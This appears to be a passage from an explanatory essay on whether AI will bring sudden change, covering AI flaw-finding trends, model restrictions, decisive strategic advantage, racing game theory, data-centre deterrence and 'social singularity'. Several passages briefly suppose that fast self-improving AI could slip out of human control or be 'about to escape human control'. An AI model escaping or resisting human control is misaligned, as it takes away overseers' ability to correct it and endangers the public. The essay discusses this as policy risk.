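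It is uncertain whether AI's ability to find flaws jumped or simply improved quickly. Yearly totals cannot show whether the rise began with a particular model, and outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the existing trend in general capability. METR looked for similar accelerations in other fields. Researchers posted 377 new combinatorics papers to a large public archive in January and 743 in July, but METR does not treat the number of papers as a measure of discoveries. It found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of progress in algorithms, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish.

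METR suggests that computer security may stand out because people have spent far more on using AI to look for flaws, or because the work suits AI unusually well. Companies may also be keeping discoveries in other fields secret. If spending is the main reason, other fields could see a similarly sharp rise once somebody pays for it, even without any new AI capability.

### Restrict the models or strengthen the defences?

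Kapoor and Narayanan call government action extraordinary when it does some or all of three things: responds to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses the normal democratic process. A president who used emergency powers to ban a model that criminals might one day misuse would do all three. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out such action, but they think it needs a much stronger justification than ordinary regulation.

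They also doubt that restricting the best models would work for long. They estimate that freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability from spreading would have to restrict those too, then perhaps license each new release and control what researchers could publish. They compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, when it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

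However, a few months can be valuable in computer security. In the hospital example, every repair would be in place after 60 days. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point when they discuss testing models before release, which they consider a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Restricting a model briefly is compatible with investing in defence, and is of little use without it.

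The greater weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's case is political. They say resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and companies to work together, and that the American government is bad at this. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as rules on transparency and auditing. If governments do not build the defences, there is little reason left to expect misuse to remain manageable. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments might then be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

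*AI is Not Normal Technology* reaches a similar conclusion about defence from the opposite premise. It argues that the West must keep improving its defences because AI is not normal and adversaries are improving their means of attack. People can therefore agree that defence is urgent without agreeing on how quickly AI will change the economy.

### Could one country gain a decisive lead?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state or company to dominate all the others. Many writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which is an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". In Thompson's milder version, the first country whose AI could improve itself might gain a lasting advantage in wealth and power.

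Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument for such an advantage before criticising it. On this argument, a country with AGI could automate most or all work and use large groups of AI systems to speed up its economy and research. It would turn the resulting wealth and technology into military power before its rivals could catch up. If AI also sped up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one too quickly for rivals to respond.

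This argument often assumes that some level of AI gives its owner dominance over anyone one level below, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with the AI of 2025, but not one whose systems were only slightly worse. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a country might need to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15 to dominate them. The size of its lead would then matter more than whether it reached AGI first.

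The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead creates. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a country six months ahead has AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's can.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
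| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The first of these rates is roughly the one from 2019 to 2025, and the second is close to recent estimates. At the third, a six-month lead would give the same advantage as a one-year lead at the second. A country's advantage could therefore grow even if its lead in time did not. Nobody knows how much better a country's AI would have to be to decide a war, so the table can't show when an advantage would become decisive.

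Rivals could also catch up. AI Snake Oil estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. It expected the gap to stay small because hundreds of thousands of people with the relevant skills work in private companies, which makes it hard to keep methods secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a follower can train its own model on a leading model's answers, which is easier than improving on the best existing models.

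A government could also steal the model. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security. Only the highest level would keep out a determined and well-funded state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not expect companies to reach level four or five within a few months. The government would still need enough chips and skilled staff to use the stolen model, but one theft could eliminate much of the leader's advantage.

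Secrecy has become a stronger objection to this reasoning now that AI companies use unreleased models for research. METR thinks these companies may be making unpublished discoveries, and notes that Anthropic has limited how much one of its public models helps with building advanced AI. Comparisons between public models could therefore understate the real lead. Theft remains possible, but rivals will find it harder to imitate the best system if they cannot see or use it.

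Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that very rapid self-improvement would make people more likely to lose control of the AI. A country that lost control of its AI would gain no strategic advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't suggest that change would be gradual, since losing control of a very powerful system could be more disruptive than one country's victory.

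### Spreading AI or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most effectively through its industries, even if another country invented it. One of his main examples is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was stronger in much of science, but America trained large numbers of engineers and applied new machinery across many industries.

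AI Snake Oil uses this theory to argue that AGI would not quickly change the world order. It found that China was well behind the United States in digitizing businesses, using cloud computing and training workers. Neither government could change this quickly.

The theory also explains why people disagree about export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to AI Snake Oil, even supporters of the controls accept that they can widen the American lead by only a few months. If AI takes decades to spread, a few months matter little "in a game of decades", but they might matter a great deal if AI could soon speed up its own development or decide a military conflict.

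Thompson makes the same connection. He can understand a government that treats AI as normal and lets the chip company Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treats AI as abnormal and restricts it. Kapoor and Narayanan see the choice as less clear-cut. They call export controls a modest and common kind of intervention, and think reasonable people can disagree about them. They object that the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because people can download capable models or use them over the internet.

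The controls on chips affect how widely a country can use an AI capability, as well as how many months it takes to get it. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has ten times as many chips. That country can run roughly ten times as many AI agents at once, whether they are searching for software flaws, testing research ideas or working for businesses. A country that had copied the best model would still be weaker if it could run only a few copies.

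### What leaving out warfare costs the argument

The AI Snake Oil essay leaves out military AI, so its claim about the world order is weaker than its claim about the economy. Ding's theory explains how countries become richer and stronger over decades, but a decisive strategic advantage would depend on whether one country could use AI to disarm or coerce another within months. Slow change in offices and factories does not rule that out.

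Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Allan Dafoe, who also studies AI and international politics, looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. An AI that designed a better drone in a day would still need factories to build it, and robotics has improved more slowly than software.

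This is a strong argument about conventional war, and the history of the atomic bomb partly supports it, since the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly. It applies less well to military uses of AI that need few new weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, or interfere with the systems that command them. An attack could then rely partly on weapons the country already had.

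The effect on nuclear deterrence could be abrupt even if AI improved gradually. Suppose an enemy has ten submarines at sea, each able to destroy several cities, and an attacker must find all of them to avoid retaliation. If the attacker has an 80% chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, its chance of finding all ten is about 11%. With a 90% chance for each, that rises to 35%, and with a 99% chance, to 90%. The modest improvement in tracking from 90% to 99% could therefore change the military balance more than all the earlier improvements.

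The calculation leaves out much that would protect the enemy, which could build more submarines, make them quieter or keep other weapons in reserve. AI could also help the enemy hide its submarines. The attacker could not safely test its system beforehand, and even a 10% chance of losing several cities should deter most governments. Still, the example shows why slow diffusion through the economy is weak evidence about nuclear stability, which may depend on a single capability held by two or three governments.

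AI might affect nuclear risk without giving anyone an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that faster military systems would leave leaders less time to decide and to use the direct lines that exist to calm a crisis. They also worry that leaders might come to rely on AI advice that favours escalation, but note that well-designed AI might give more reliable advice than frightened officials.

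### When people act on what they expect

A government that believed its rival could find all its submarines might put its weapons on higher alert or strike first, even if that belief was false. Similarly, the expectation that AI will soon cross a threshold could cause sudden change before AI crosses it, or even if no threshold exists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game theory table to show why a government might think it had to race to AGI. The numbers in the table give the value of each outcome to that government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing, because a race makes catastrophes more likely and the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

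| Government's choice | Racers' view: rival holds back | Racers' view: rival races | Revised: rival holds back | Revised: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Those who favor racing think a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this is no longer true with their revised numbers, because a government gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't, so the revised numbers alone would give a cautious government a reason to race.

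Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival would race with a probability of 50% if the government held back and 90% if it raced. On average, holding back is then worth 1.5 under both sets of numbers, while racing is worth 1.2 with the revised numbers and 2.2 with the racers' numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact values, which they chose to show how the outcomes rank.

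In 2025 they saw little sign that the race had started. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models. They feared that talk of an inevitable race could persuade governments to start one. Agreements that each side could check and enforce would reduce the danger, since neither would have to trust the other's promises.

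Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a race, a deterrence plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals might start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

The plan works only if each government believes that its rivals could attack and that they regard superintelligence as dangerous enough to justify it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state might hide its project, and that a rival might wrongly suspect a hidden project and attack an ordinary data centre. As security improved, sabotage and cyber attacks might stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. Better algorithms could eventually let a state build dangerous AI without a large data centre that rivals could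 attack.

They still think deterrence deserves further study, because it might delay the most dangerous systems while governments prepared for them. It is unclear whether deterrence would be safer than a race, since either could lead to nuclear war. Deterrence matters to the question of sudden change because a government following this plan might bomb another country's data centre over what it expected the AI inside to become, possibly years before that AI had any effect on the economy.

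Investors and the public can act on expectations too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and Nvidia's shares lost about a sixth of their value in a day. Few businesses were using the model yet, but investors had changed their minds about how many chips AI would need.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the most extreme case a "social singularity". This is a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect a "technological singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The break can happen whether or not that point comes. He compares the process to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

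Jedlička, a philosopher, developed the idea in response to scenarios in which people slowly lose control of society to AI and hardly resist. He finds such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. He can imagine one political movement of people whose income depends on AI and another of people who have lost work or independence because of it. Skilled professionals who feared for their jobs might organise better than earlier workers.

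The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, showed in 1978 why such movements can be hard to predict. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot even if no one else does, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so an opinion survey would hardly distinguish them.

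Jedlička's paper is conceptual and includes no data on how likely a social singularity is. The protests he lists have not stopped AI from spreading, and he acknowledges that governments might suppress a larger movement or that people might get used to AI. Differences between countries also make a single worldwide break less likely. He thinks the European Union's stronger welfare systems might reduce unrest over lost jobs, and that China's government has more power to control AI and public debate about it.

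A strong enough reaction could also prevent the event people feared. If voters became convinced that AI was about to escape human control, they might support a government that closed the largest data centres. AI would then never reach the expected threshold, but the companies, their investors and everyone who relied on their systems would still experience a sudden change.
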